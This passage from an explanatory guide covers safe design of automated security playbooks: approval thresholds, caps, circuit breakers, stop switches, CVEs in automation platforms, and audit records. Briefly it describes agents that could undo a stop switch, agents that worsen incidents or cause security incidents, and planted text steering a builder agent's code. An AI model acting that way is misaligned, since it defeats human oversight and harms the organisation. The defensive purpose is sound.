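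Enriquez also describes a real incident from spring 2025, in which automated containment confused the defenders without any trick by the attacker. An employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The security analysts didn't realise Defender had done this, mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack, and called in the security leadership. Microsoft now marks such incidents with an "Attack Disruption" tag and a yellow banner. A generated playbook should put its own name in every message and ticket, so that analysts can tell its actions from an attacker's.

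**The main defence is to require two independent signals before disabling an account.** Suppose a company has 5,000 accounts and two detection rules, each of which wrongly flags 1% of accounts a day. Each rule alone would wrongly flag 50 accounts a day. If their errors are unrelated, both rules would wrongly flag the same account only 0.01% of the time, which is about one account every two days.

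That calculation applies only to accidents, because an attacker may be able to cause both signals at once. Requiring two rules that both count failed sign-ins in the same log adds almost no protection. A better second signal is something the attacker can't produce from outside, such as malware on the employee's computer or a suspicious change made after a successful login. If only one signal is present, the playbook can send the case to an analyst.

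The drawback is slower containment when a real attack raises only one alert. Microsoft's warning about minutes of extra access applies here, so a team might reserve immediate action for a few signals that are very hard to fake. A cap on the number of accounts a playbook may disable would also limit the harm from a staged alarm.

Excluding important accounts from automated containment protects them from staged alarms, but it also gives attackers a reason to target them. Microsoft's documentation advises against exclusions because they weaken protection, while a Microsoft spokesperson suggested using them selectively. Excluding a short list of emergency accounts is a reasonable compromise if those accounts have strong sign-in protection and any use of them alerts a person. Excluding every administrator would leave some of the most valuable accounts without automated containment.

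### Breaking into the automation platform

An attacker who controls the automation platform can change or switch off its playbooks and use the credentials it stores for the directory, the ticketing system and other tools, without having to fool a model or a detection rule. Vulnerabilities disclosed in the past year show two ways to break into such a platform.

*CVE-2025-68613*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a critical flaw in n8n, the workflow platform whose templates Yang and colleagues used. n8n lets users put small formulas, called expressions, into their workflows. Affected versions didn't isolate these expressions well enough from the system that ran them, so a logged-in user who could configure a workflow could run any code with n8n's own privileges, read sensitive data and modify other workflows.

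n8n's developers fixed the flaw in versions 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0. The database published the entry in December 2025, and on 11 March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations that can't upgrade immediately should let only fully trusted users create or edit workflows, and run n8n with restricted system privileges and network access. NVD warns that these measures don't remove the risk and are suitable only for a short time.

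Builder agents make the advice about trusted users harder to follow, because vendors promote them as a way for more people to write automation. They could also let an outsider without an account exploit this kind of flaw, by planting text that influences the expressions an agent writes for a trusted user. NVD doesn't report such a case, but a team that adds a builder agent should treat every source of text the agent reads as able to edit its workflows.

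The other flaw was in the Microsoft Teams integration for Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XSOAR and XSIAM platforms. According to the company's advisory, *CVE-2026-0234 Cortex XSOAR*, the integration didn't properly verify cryptographic signatures, which prove who sent a message, so someone could access and modify protected resources without logging in. Palo Alto Networks rated the flaw high severity and fixed it in version 1.5.52 of the integration. It said it knew of no malicious exploitation.

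The integration has its own version number, so a team that checks only the main platform's version could miss the fix. Chat integrations deserve particular attention if people use them to answer approval requests, because a platform that can't verify who sent a message might accept a forged approval.

Microsoft hosts Sentinel's generator and is responsible for patching it, but customers control which credentials they store there. Credentials with narrow permissions limit what an attacker who steals them can do. Microsoft's guidance on Sentinel integrations recommends limiting each connection to the tenants, workspaces, queues or resources that the automation needs.

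Isolation matters most for the credentials needed to recover from an attack. The automation platform shouldn't store a password for the emergency accounts, the keys to its own backups, or a credential that can grant new permissions in the directory. Otherwise an attacker who takes over the platform can also control the recovery. An administrator should be able to revoke the playbooks' credentials from Entra ID without signing in to the platform.

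Installing a patch fixes the vulnerability but doesn't revoke credentials that an attacker has copied. After a suspected break-in, the team should replace every secret the platform could read, starting with those that could be used to disable accounts or isolate machines. It should also compare the active playbooks and their rules with copies saved before the break-in, because a small exception the attacker added would still work after the patch.

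## Deciding what may run without approval, and how to stop it

An approval gate before line 5 of the account-disabling playbook lets an administrator prevent a wrong lockout, but it also gives a real attacker more time. People who build security and operations software disagree about which risk matters more, and about whether AI agents should act before anyone has looked at the problem.

### Aubley's case for autonomous defence

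In *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026), Aubley argues that attackers now use AI and move faster than people can respond, so defenders should let AI detect and fix threats at machine speed. Aubley runs Sevii, which sells software for this. In *The AI Cybersecurity Gap Between Attackers and Defenders* (2026), Aubley adds that attackers have no approval chains or governance committees to slow them down.

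Attackers can move faster than a slow approval process. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) cites CrowdStrike's figures for 2025, in which criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. The fastest took 27 seconds. If a SOC needs an hour to approve a containment action, the average intruder will have reached another machine or a more powerful account before the approval comes.

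It is less clear that AI is the reason. MalwareTech points out that the average was already falling before ChatGPT came out, and describes AI-automated attacks as extremely rare. But Thomas's *Security at machine speed* reports live demonstrations in which AI-driven attacks took full control of a network in under a minute. Thomas also runs a security company, and demonstrations are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. Some of MalwareTech's evidence, however, is dated. It includes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, took over an undefended practice network in only 3 of 10 attempts, and stronger models have come out since.

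Even if AI explained all of the speed, that would only mean defenders need to respond quickly, which doesn't have to involve AI. MalwareTech wants immediate quarantine and credential lockout for alerts that are rarely false, such as those for stolen password data, and notes that ordinary endpoint security software can already do this. The seven-line playbook can too, because it runs without a model.

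Much of the delay also comes after the SOC has recognised an attack, while other departments discuss what to do. MalwareTech calculates that if remediation takes 30 minutes, the average intruder is faster than the response, even when an AI spots the attack in milliseconds. Sevii's product handles remediation too. SecurityWeek's *Sevii Targets AI-Speed Attacks With Preemptive Autonomous Defense* puts the product's whole process at 2 to 15 minutes and a typical AI attack at 30 seconds to 30 minutes. The fastest attacks would therefore still finish before the product had responded.

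In the SC Media column *How autonomous defense and remediation stands up to AI cyber threats*, Aubley calls for a response "without a human in the loop" but would still have the team approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems.

### Tane and Hochstein on agents as first responders

*On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) makes a similar case for operational faults, such as a failed software update. Companies keep an engineer on call to answer alerts at any hour. Tane argues that most of those alerts never needed a person, and that an agent should investigate every alert, fix what it can, and page an engineer only when it can't work out the problem. Tane is building a product for this, Polylane.

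Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives some support. The company's AI agent is the first responder when its software testing and release systems fail, and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The agent isn't always right, and it most often proposes fixes as code changes, which an engineer reviews and merges. Anthropic sells the agent, and the article gives no error rate.

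Companies have for years let software fix simple faults automatically, without language models. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, cites Facebook's automatic system for rebooting servers and fixing hardware problems.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, agrees that agents will handle many cases successfully, but worries about a complex incident in which they try to fix the problem and make it worse before any person joins. The engineers then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein cites Ashby's law, a principle from control theory that a controller has to be more complex to handle a wider range of situations. Added complexity lets agents deal with more faults, but it also makes their behaviour harder to predict.

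Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent can tell when a problem is beyond it. Tane suggests a trial in which an agent with read-only access handles one noisy alert for two weeks, while engineers count how often they reach a conclusion that the agent missed. This is a safe way to test routine work and takes little effort, but the trial will probably not include the rare incident that Hochstein describes.

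Hochstein's scenario is a prediction. The nearest precedent is the AWS outage of October 2025. Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* (2025) reports that ordinary automation both caused the failure and made recovery harder. Aubley and Hochstein also draw opposite lessons from a 2026 event in which OpenAI's agents caused security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Aubley concludes that people can't keep up with an AI attacker, while Hochstein concludes that agents pursue goals in ways nobody expects, which is a reason for caution about putting them in charge of defence.

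A fixed playbook is much easier to predict than the agents in this debate, though it can still disable an account that an analyst has just re-enabled. A builder agent that repairs playbooks in production is closer to what Hochstein fears, because it could change the playbook while analysts are trying to understand it.

### A threshold for acting without approval

A team can make the choice for each action with three estimates. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, L the loss avoided by acting at once instead of waiting for approval, and C the cost of acting wrongly. Acting at once gains L when the alert is real and costs C when it is false, so it pays on average when:

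```
p × L > (1 - p) × C
p > C / (C + L)
```

The figures below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the target.

| Target | C | L | Act without approval if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | $2,000 | $50,000 | about 4% |
| Critical server | $500,000 | $50,000 | about 91% |
| Ordinary laptop, if an approver answers within minutes | $2,000 | $5,000 | about 29% |

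The same alert, with a 50% chance of being real, would therefore justify isolating the laptop immediately but not the server. The last row shows that L includes only the damage an attack does during the wait for approval, so a faster approver makes L smaller and strengthens the case for asking.

Vendors often state their policy only in terms of confidence. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026), for example, describes a product that contains "high-confidence" account threats by itself. A buyer also needs to know what a mistake would cost. Microsoft's 99% for attack disruption is above the threshold for the critical server, but if L is $50,000, it would be too low for any system where a wrong action costs more than $4.95 million.

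The rule assumes that the approver always decides correctly and that asking has no downside. The estimates it uses will also be rough. A team can easily guess C for a laptop from help desk records, but L is harder to estimate because it depends on attacks that the company has mostly not had. The roughness matters only if p is close to the threshold under some reasonable guess, in which case the team should keep the gate until it has better data.

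### When many alerts are wrong together

The rule applies to each alert separately, so it is too permissive when many alerts are wrong for the same reason. Suppose the laptop's figures also fit an employee's account at the invented company that changes its VPN provider. One in ten of the company's impossible-travel alerts is real, so p is 10%, well above 4%. On an ordinary day, acting immediately on 40 alerts saves $200,000 on the four real ones and costs $72,000 on the 36 false ones, a net gain of $128,000.

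The VPN change then produces 1,200 false alerts in ten minutes. At $2,000 each, they cost $2.4 million, as much as almost 19 ordinary days gain.

The estimate of p came from those ordinary days. For alerts in the burst, the true chance is close to zero, but a playbook that evaluates one alert at a time can't detect that. A larger sample of past alerts wouldn't have helped unless it included a similar event.

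C is also too low. The $2,000 figure is based on the help desk restoring an account the same morning, which it can't do for 1,200 people at once. If each lockout in the burst costs $10,000, the total is $12 million and the threshold rises to about 17%, so acting at once would no longer be justified under the rule, even with p at 10%.

Errors also occur together when an attacker causes them deliberately, when a vendor changes its detection logic, or when several playbooks rely on the same wrong reputation score. The rule is therefore a reasonable guide to a single action, but a team needs separate limits on how many actions a playbook can take.

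### Which actions need an approval gate

C depends mostly on how easily the team can reverse an action and how many people or systems it reaches. An action's consequences may last after the team has reversed it. *Autonomic Security* (2026), a post on a practitioner's blog, gives the example of a disabled service account. Re-enabling it is trivial, but nobody can reverse a payroll run that failed at two in the morning because the account was off. Practitioners sometimes consider only whether the action itself can be reversed. MalwareTech, for example, argues that a team can always reconnect a computer and unlock an account, but can't undo a ransomware attack.

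The table ranks common actions from the safest to the most dangerous.

| Action | How to reverse it | Reach of a mistake | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an account or a file | Nothing to reverse | None | No |
| Open a ticket or post a message | Close or delete it | The SOC's own queue | No, but limit the number |
| End a user's sessions | The user signs in again | One person, for minutes | No |
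| Isolate an ordinary laptop | Release it | One person, for hours | No, if the alert type is rarely false |
| Disable an ordinary employee's account | Re-enable it | One person, and any program that uses the account | No, if two independent signals agree and the number is below a cap |
| Block an outside address for the whole company | Remove the block | Everyone who uses that service | Yes, unless threat data confirm the address is malicious and no business service uses it |
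| Disable a service account or isolate a server | Re-enable it, then repair whatever failed meanwhile | Every system that depends on it | Yes |
| Disable an administrator's account | Another administrator re-enables it | The team's ability to repair anything else | Yes, from a different administrator |
| Delete data or wipe a machine | Restore a backup, if one exists | Possibly permanent | Always, from two people |

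Whether an action can be undone also depends on the tool that carries it out. Microsoft says that Defender users can undo most automatic remediation, such as quarantining a file, but not actions taken through Live Response, its tool for working on a machine remotely. A playbook that used Live Response to remove a file would belong further down the table than one that quarantined it.

*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a public set of rules for AI agents and SOAR playbooks, sets similar limits. An analyst must approve before a playbook isolates a machine that the company has tagged as production or high-value, or disables an account with administrative privileges. Disabling any other account requires several corroborating high-confidence alerts, such as impossible travel. At the VPN company, that alert is false nine times out of ten, so a team should measure how often its own alerts are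 false before accepting someone else's list of reliable ones.

Government cybersecurity agencies also want to keep human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. CISA (2026) and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released the guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, on 1 May 2026. In a passage quoted by the AI company TinyFish, it tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Aubley also keeps approval for high-value systems, so the practical dispute is mostly about ordinary laptops and accounts, where the threshold rule usually favours acting.

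An action can be partial. Microsoft has added a way to contain critical machines based on their role, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities*. If a playbook can block only the suspicious connections to a server and leave its normal service running, C falls, and the action may no longer need approval.

### Why frequent approval requests lose their value

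A cautious team might require human approval for every step. *Autonomic Security* describes the result in many SOAR projects as "expensive alert routing with a human checkpoint on every node". The playbooks never ran often enough for anyone to trust them, so in practice they automated only ticket creation.

Approvers also stop paying attention. Tane describes alerts that everyone acknowledges without reading. On TianPan.co, tian, who writes about AI engineering, describes an on-call team that muted its pages because they all looked alike and none led to action. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which is about weapons, argues that automation bias and short decision times turn human supervision into rubber-stamping, and a SOC administrator working at two in the morning has both problems.

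At the VPN company, an approval gate before line 5 of the playbook would send the approver 40 requests a day, and the right answer to 36 of them would be Ignore. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 80 minutes a day and train the approver to press Ignore. On the morning of the change, the gate would send 1,200 requests, which would take 40 hours to review.

If most requests are correct, the habit runs the other way and the approver presses Block every time. The threshold rule can include this. Let a be the share of false requests that the approver wrongly allows, and assume the approver allows all the real ones. Waiting then prevents only part of the cost of wrong actions:

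```
p > (1 - a) × C / ((1 - a) × C + L)
```

For the critical server, the threshold is 91% if the approver makes no mistakes, but it falls to 50% if the approver approves 90% of false requests. It falls because approval then stops only 10% of false requests, while the delay does just as much harm. Isolating the server is no safer.

A team can measure how often approvers catch a bad request by occasionally sending a false one about a test account and recording the answer. It should also track how long approvers take, because an administrator who approves every request within three seconds isn't reading the evidence.

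The better remedy is to ask for approval less often. Actions near the top of the table can run without it, and a single request can cover many alerts with the same cause. Each request should show the evidence, the exact target, whatever depends on that target, and how to reverse the action. Elastic's *From Alert Fatigue to Agentic Response* describes an agent that names the machine to isolate and leaves the isolation to a fixed workflow, so the model can't generate its own command. But an approver who sees only the name "host123" still can't tell whether that machine runs payroll.

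The approval request also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. For an ordinary laptop, the playbook could isolate the machine after five minutes without an answer. For a server, it should page a second person and leave the machine running.

A gate need not be permanent. tian proposes that an agent start by describing problems, then propose fixes, then act with approval, and finally act alone within limits. The agent advances on evidence, and after a failure the team demotes it only for the kind of action that went wrong. *Trust, Then Autonomy* likewise bases each step on operational evidence instead of a product roadmap. For a playbook, that evidence is the record of requests at its gate. If people approved 300 requests in a row and every one turned out to be right, the gate is a good candidate for removal, provided the record includes some unusual days.

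### Lists of protected assets

A protected list names accounts and machines that a playbook may not restrict by itself. Microsoft offers such lists for its automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, each group of devices can be set to full automatic remediation, one of several levels of approval, or no automated response. Customers have to open a support case to switch off the whole feature.

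Those settings apply to Microsoft's own automatic responses. A generated playbook sends its own request to Microsoft Graph, so a team should assume it needs a separate list.

It is hard to find out which systems belong on the list of those the SOC may not contain. *Autonomic Security* argues that companies never finish a complete inventory of their systems, and proposes instead that the owners of important applications register them by a deadline. After that, the SOC may contain anything that isn't on the list. This gives the work to the people who know which account runs payroll. The paper also argues that if finance forgets to register that account, the broken payroll "is not a security failure". This is less convincing, because the employees still don't get paid. A team can catch some omissions by searching sign-in logs for accounts that are active at the same minute every night, since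 these probably belong to programs.

Most entries on the list should require approval for automated action rather than be completely exempt from it. Attackers look for exempt accounts, and exempt machines lose the protection of an automated response. Microsoft reports that once Defender took account of which assets were critical, it disrupted attacks on high-value assets several days earlier in 40% of the incidents where it acted. That is the vendor's own figure, but it illustrates the delay a blanket exemption could cause.

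### Caps, circuit breakers and where to put them

A cap limits how many actions a playbook can take in a given time. After its outage, AWS planned a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail (InfoQ, 2025). With this limit, faulty health checks can't take everything out of service.

A circuit breaker pauses the playbook until a person restarts it, whereas a cap allows more wrong actions every hour that the fault lasts. The VPN company normally gets about one alert every 36 minutes. A breaker set to trip at 20 alerts in ten minutes would trip ten seconds into the burst, before the first 30-second run had finished. It should count alerts as well as completed actions, because dozens of other runs are already under way by the time the first action is completed.

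The same delay can defeat a badly built cap. With 60 runs in progress, each could check the count, find it below ten, and disable an account. One place has to do the counting and finish with each request before it takes the next. The simplest design is a small service, or gateway, between the playbooks and the directory:

```
when a playbook asks to disable an account:
    if the stop switch is on:                       refuse, tell an analyst
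    if it is an emergency account:                  refuse, tell an analyst
    if it is on the protected list:                 ask a person
    if 10 accounts were disabled in the last hour:  ask a person
    otherwise: save the account's current state, add 1 to the count, disable it
```

The gateway holds the credential that can disable accounts, and the playbooks hold only a credential for the gateway. Nothing a builder agent writes in line 5 can then get around the cap, and one cap covers all the playbooks together. Sentinel's generator can call any system with an API, so it could use a gateway like this. But someone has to build and maintain the gateway, and an attacker who breaks into it gets the credential that can disable accounts. If the gateway or its list is unavailable, the playbook should send the alert to an analyst instead of looking for another way to act.

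Attackers can exploit caps and breakers too. Someone who knows that 20 alerts will pause the playbook could trigger 20 false ones before starting the real attack. A tripped breaker therefore has to page a person immediately, and the SOC should keep the exact limits confidential.

### Containment that expires

A playbook can also limit how long each restriction lasts. For example, a disabled account might be re-enabled after four hours unless an analyst has confirmed the attack. This helps most when false alerts are common, because a mistaken restriction that nobody notices then lasts hours instead of a week.

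If the alert was real, restoring the account when a time limit expires gives it back to the attacker. MalwareTech warns that an intruder the SOC has removed can get back in with stolen credentials that nobody has replaced. The playbook should therefore end the account's sessions and force a new password before restoring access. In Sevii's process, as SecurityWeek describes it, the software disables the account, ends its sessions, forces a password reset and cleans the laptop, then releases the laptop after a final validation rather than after a set time.

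A restriction that expires after a fixed time suits ordinary employees and weak alerts. For administrators, or when the evidence of an attack is strong, the restriction should last until a person lifts it. Since generated playbooks in Sentinel don't run on a schedule, a separate job has to lift expired restrictions, and it must keep working when someone switches the playbook off.

### The stop switch

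When a playbook goes wrong, the person on call must be able to stop it with one action that the playbook can't block or undo. A team that uses a gateway can put a stop switch there. Otherwise, the team has to disconnect the playbook from its alerts, deactivate it, or revoke its credentials.

Disconnecting a playbook from its alerts prevents new runs but may not end those in progress. Revoking its client secret stops it from getting new access tokens, but a token it already holds may work until it expires. A team should start a slow test run, try to stop it, and see what still happens.

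Any analyst on shift should be able to stop a playbook, but only someone who understands what went wrong should restart it. A needless stop slows the SOC somewhat, but that usually does less harm than waiting for a manager to respond. The builder agent should have no access to the stop switch. An agent whose job is to repair failing playbooks might treat the stop as a fault and undo it. Hochstein predicts a similar struggle between people and agents.

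The switch is useless if the people who need it can't sign in. At least two emergency accounts should be able to reach the switch and the directory without depending on the company's VPN or any system the playbooks can restrict. Two people should know where to find the credentials, and the team should practise using them, because an untested password may not work.

### Testing the reversal

*Autonomic Security* proposes that a team shouldn't automate a containment action it can't explain or can't reverse within 60 seconds. The post also warns against sending requests to lift containment through the help desk, where they can wait for days, because the business will remember the delay rather than the fast detection.

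Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes an Action center where analysts can undo the system's actions by re-enabling users and releasing devices. Accounts that a team's own playbook disables through Microsoft Graph may not appear there, so the team needs its own list of what the playbook changed and a script to undo those changes.

The list has to include each account's earlier state. Suppose the playbook disables an account that was already disabled because the employee had left. A script that re-enables every account on the list would give that former employee access again. The gateway therefore saves each account's current state before it acts.

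A realistic test runs the disable action on 50 test accounts, some of them already disabled, and times how long a night-shift analyst takes to return each one to its original state. Restoring one account in 60 seconds doesn't show that a thousand can be restored quickly, since at that speed it would take almost 17 hours by hand.

### What a cap of ten accounts an hour saves and costs

With a cap of ten, only the first ten accounts lose access on the morning of the VPN change, and the other 1,190 alerts go to analysts. The help desk has 100 minutes of work instead of 200 hours. There is about an 88% chance that none of the ten is one of the 15 service accounts, so payroll probably runs.

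The analysts still have 1,190 alerts, but someone who sees that all the sign-ins come from the new provider's addresses can close them together. If nobody notices and the waiting alerts go back to the playbook every hour, it will have disabled 80 accounts by 5 p.m.

Now suppose a phishing campaign has stolen 200 employees' passwords, and the attacker starts using all of them within ten minutes. All 200 alerts are real. Without a cap, the playbook would disable the accounts almost as fast as the alerts arrive, but the cap stops it after ten and leaves the other 190 accounts open to the attacker.

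| | No cap | Cap, and nobody reacts | Cap, and an analyst decides after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN change, 1,200 false alerts | 1,200 employees lose access | 80 lose access by five in the afternoon | 10 lose access |
| Stolen passwords, 200 real alerts | All 200 accounts off within minutes | 10 off at once, the last after 19 hours | 10 off at once, the other 190 after 15 minutes |

If each account left open costs $50,000, the cap could cost $9.5 million in the attack, while it saves about $2.4 million in the VPN change. At those figures, a cap that nobody watches saves money overall only if false bursts are at least four times as common as real mass compromises. The true break-even ratio is uncertain, because 190 stolen accounts in one attack probably don't cause 190 separate losses, and 1,200 simultaneous lockouts cost more than $2,000 each.

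Letting an analyst lift the cap improves both outcomes. Fifteen minutes is about half the average time an intruder takes to reach a second machine, but it is far too slow to stop the fastest intruders. The message announcing the cap should therefore list the waiting accounts and whatever their alerts have in common, with one button to disable all the accounts and another to dismiss them.

Above the cap, the playbook could still end the sessions of the other 190 accounts and require a fresh sign-in with a second factor, such as a code on the employee's phone. This milder step would stop an attacker who has only passwords. On the morning of the VPN change, the same step would interrupt 1,190 people for a minute or two, provided the playbook did it only once per person. Otherwise each new sign-in through the VPN could raise another alert and interrupt them again.

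## Keeping records and auditing playbooks over time

When an employee asks why their account stopped working, the SOC should be able to trace the lockout back through the run, the code and the approval to the original request. To do that, it must have set up record-keeping before the lockout. The SOC should also check playbooks regularly, because a playbook that was correct when it was approved can become wrong even if its code hasn't changed.

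### What to record

An auditor needs three sets of records:

| Record for | Contents |
|---|---|
| Each playbook | Owner, purpose, status, connected systems, alert fields it reads, next review date |
| Each version | Request, approved plan, builder agent and model version, exact code, automation rule, permissions, test results, and the names of the author, reviewer and activator |
| Each run | Alert, playbook version, run identity, every action and its target, the other system's reply, any approver, and the outcome |

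The owner should be a named person with a deputy, because when a playbook is assigned to "the SOC", nobody is responsible for it once its author leaves.

Teams that use Sentinel's generator have to save their prompts themselves, because Microsoft keeps them only as long as it needs to generate the output, unless the customer opts in. This is good for privacy, but the conversation that explains a strange line of code may be gone when an auditor looks for it.

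The model version is harder to record. Microsoft identifies the model only as a variant of GPT, and may change the instructions it adds to users' requests in a service update. If the product shows no version number, the team can record the date the agent wrote each playbook. When an engineer finds a fault in one playbook, the team can use the date to find others that the agent wrote in the same period. The date isn't enough to recreate the code, because the same request can produce a different program the next day.

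Each saved version of a playbook has to include the automation rule as well as the Python file. Microsoft lets customers export automation rules as JSON files and keep them under version control, which stores every version with its date and author. A team should check that the export includes the enhanced alert triggers that generated playbooks use.

A run record for the account-disabling playbook could look like this:

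```
run 8841    disable-account, version 5, identity app-disable-account
alert       A-5521, user name "john.doe"
02:14:07    searched for "john.doe"    2 accounts found
02:14:09    disabled john.doe          accepted, was enabled
02:14:10    disabled john.doerr        accepted, was enabled
02:14:12    opened ticket 30417
```

"Accepted" means only that the directory didn't reject the request. An analyst later adds a separate entry recording whether the alert was real. Without that entry, the team can't calculate how often the playbook acts on false positives.

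### Who should hold the logs

A log made of a playbook's own messages is weak evidence because it repeats any false report of success. The directory's log is better because Entra ID writes it, and the playbook can't change it unless someone has given its credentials permission to do so.

The run identity and the builder agent may need to add log entries, but neither should be able to edit or delete them. Someone outside the SOC, such as an infrastructure team, should administer the log store. Otherwise an engineer who activated a faulty playbook could also remove the evidence.

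The Australian Signals Directorate recommends sending logs to a secured repository first and having the SIEM collect them from there, because processing in a SIEM can damage the original logs. The repository can be in a separate part of the network that accepts only incoming log traffic. The SOAR platform usually has to be outside that part, because isolation would limit its ability to act on other systems.

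When a customer clicks Enable in Sentinel, however, Microsoft by default sends the health and audit data to the customer's Sentinel workspace "and nowhere else", so whoever administers the workspace also controls the evidence about it. The customer should add other destinations in the diagnostic settings.

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that organisations new to detection keep administrative and security logs for at least a year, and informational logs for 90 days. Those periods suit run records but are too short for approvals. If a team approves a playbook in March 2026 and deletes the approval after a year, an auditor investigating why the playbook locked out the wrong person in June 2027 will have the record of the run but can't find out who approved the playbook. Teams should therefore keep requests, code and approvals for as long as the playbook is in use, plus the retention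 period for its final run.

Missing entries are easy to overlook. The Directorate warns that a failed query often returns nothing, which people can mistake for having nothing to report. Comparing the number of matching alerts with the number of run records each day reveals the gap. If 40 alerts matched the rule and the store holds 31 run records, nine runs either failed to start or left no record.

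### What Sentinel records about generated playbooks

Bertram reports that results from enhanced alert triggers appear in an incident's Activity tab but not in the Sentinel Health table, where customers can search for failures across the workspace. Microsoft's documentation is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. Its list of resources with health monitoring includes playbooks and defines them as Azure Logic Apps workflows, which generated playbooks are not, but the list may be older than the generator.

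Even for Logic Apps playbooks, the table covers only part of a run. According to Microsoft's *Monitor the health of your automation rules and playbooks*, it records when Sentinel triggers a playbook, but customers need separate Logic Apps logs to see what happens during the run. A generated playbook has no Logic Apps logs and returns no output when it runs.

This gap means that a dashboard built on the Health table may show no failures for generated playbooks because it has no data about them. It also means that an auditor who wants a list of every account one playbook disabled last month may have to open incidents one at a time. It is unclear where results appear if an alert never becomes part of an incident, which can happen when a detection rule has incident creation switched off.

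Recording changes is a bigger problem than recording runs. Sentinel has a good format for changes to detection rules (Microsoft calls them analytics rules). It logs which properties changed, the settings before and after, who made the change, when, and from which address. But according to Microsoft's setup page, this auditing covers only detection rules. If a colleague widened the automation rule that starts the account-disabling playbook, the Sentinel audit table would have no entry for it.

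Microsoft's application card nevertheless says that its role and activation requirements ensure "an audit trail exists", but it doesn't describe what the trail contains. Microsoft's audit logs for automation were still in preview in November 2026, so the gap may be closing. A team can check in an hour by activating a harmless playbook, triggering it, making it fail once, widening its rule and switching it off, then looking for each of those five events in the logs. The team needs its own record of any event that is missing. The gateway from the previous section is a good place to write one, because every request to disable an account passes through it.

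### Tracing one disabled account back to the request

In this invented case, John Doerr can't sign in on the morning of 3 December 2026, though nobody suspects him of anything. The auditor starts from his account and works backwards.

| Record | What the auditor finds | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Directory log | The application app-disable-account disabled john.doerr at 02:14 | A playbook, an administrator or an attacker could have done it |
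| Run record | Run 8841 of version 5 disabled both john.doe and john.doerr | The auditor knows the playbook but not the version or the alert |
| Saved alert | The alert contained only "john.doe" | The fault could be in the alert or in the lookup |
| Code of version 5 | Line 3 finds every name that starts with the alert's value | Only today's code is available, and someone may have fixed it since |
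| Version history | Version 4 looked for an exact match, and the builder agent changed this on 6 July | The fault could date from the first version |
| Change request | An engineer asked the agent to "make the lookup work again" | The engineer may or may not have asked for a looser match |
| Tests and approval | The engineer replayed 20 alerts, none involving similar names, then approved and activated the version alone | Nobody can tell who accepted the change, or on what evidence |

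The original request, from March, required the playbook to stop if the lookup found more than one account. Version 5 dropped that condition. The cause was therefore the July edit and a review by only one person. An auditor with only the directory log and the current code might have wrongly blamed the original design or the alert.

The auditor then has to go forwards again, because Doerr may not be the only victim. To find everyone else the looser match caught, the auditor searches the run records for version 5 and compares the name in each alert with the accounts disabled. Some of these people may have called the help desk months ago and got their access back without anyone asking why they lost it.

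Time zones and gateways often complicate a trace like this. Logs from different systems may use different time zones, so the same event can appear at 02:14 in one and 03:14 in another. Matching entries by a shared run number is safer than matching them by time. If a gateway holds the only credential that can disable accounts, the first step of the trace changes because the directory log shows only the gateway, which then has to record which playbook made each request.

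### How an approved playbook becomes wrong without an edit

The engineer in the example was reacting to a real change, the July 2026 update to Sentinel's Account Name field. For conditions that stopped matching, sagiyagen365 recommended on Microsoft's blog replacing strict comparisons with "Contains" or "Starts with". That keeps a condition working both before and after the change, and is harmless in a rule that sorts tickets. But a playbook that disables accounts whose names start with "john.doe" would also disable john.doerr. The update added fields for the domain and the full sign-in name, so a containment playbook can match the sign-in name exactly.

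A change of data format can remove a safeguard without causing an error. socautomators, in *Possible breaking change for Sentinel*, described a change to results exported from advanced hunting, a search tool in Defender. Yes-or-no values were to become the words True and False instead of 1 and 0, and users had until 25 February 2026 to update their scripts. Suppose an older playbook uses such a value to recognise protected accounts:

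```
if account.protected == 1:  ask a person
otherwise:                  disable the account
```

The word "True" doesn't equal 1, so after the change this playbook disables every protected account it receives.

Other changes stop a playbook from running. Microsoft planned to end an older method of starting playbooks directly from detection rules in March 2026, three years after announcing the change. Customers had to move those playbooks to automation rules, and Microsoft supplied a tool to find the affected playbooks. AnthonyPorter points out that after the move to the Defender portal, traditional playbooks can no longer start on individual alerts from Defender XDR. Microsoft adds that customers who connected Defender XDR to several workspaces will receive its data in only one, and must transfer their automation rules to that workspace.

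Changes inside the company also break playbooks, and they come without release notes. If the finance department renames the account svc-payroll to fin-payroll, a playbook that skips names beginning with "svc-" will no longer skip that account. After a merger, two people in different domains may share a name that used to be unique.

The inventory helps if it lists the alert fields, API calls and naming rules that each playbook depends on. When a vendor announces a change, an engineer can search the list instead of reading every playbook. To catch unannounced changes, the team can regularly run a test with two test accounts, test.doe and test.doerr. They send an alert that names test.doe, and the playbook passes if it disables that account and leaves test.doerr active. An engineer then resets both accounts. The test catches playbooks that have stopped working and playbooks that disable accounts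 they shouldn't.

### When a change needs new approval

Approval should apply to one exact version of a playbook's code, together with its rule and permissions. Anything else that runs on live alerts is unapproved, whether a person, a builder agent or a vendor made the change. How much review a change needs depends on what it could affect.

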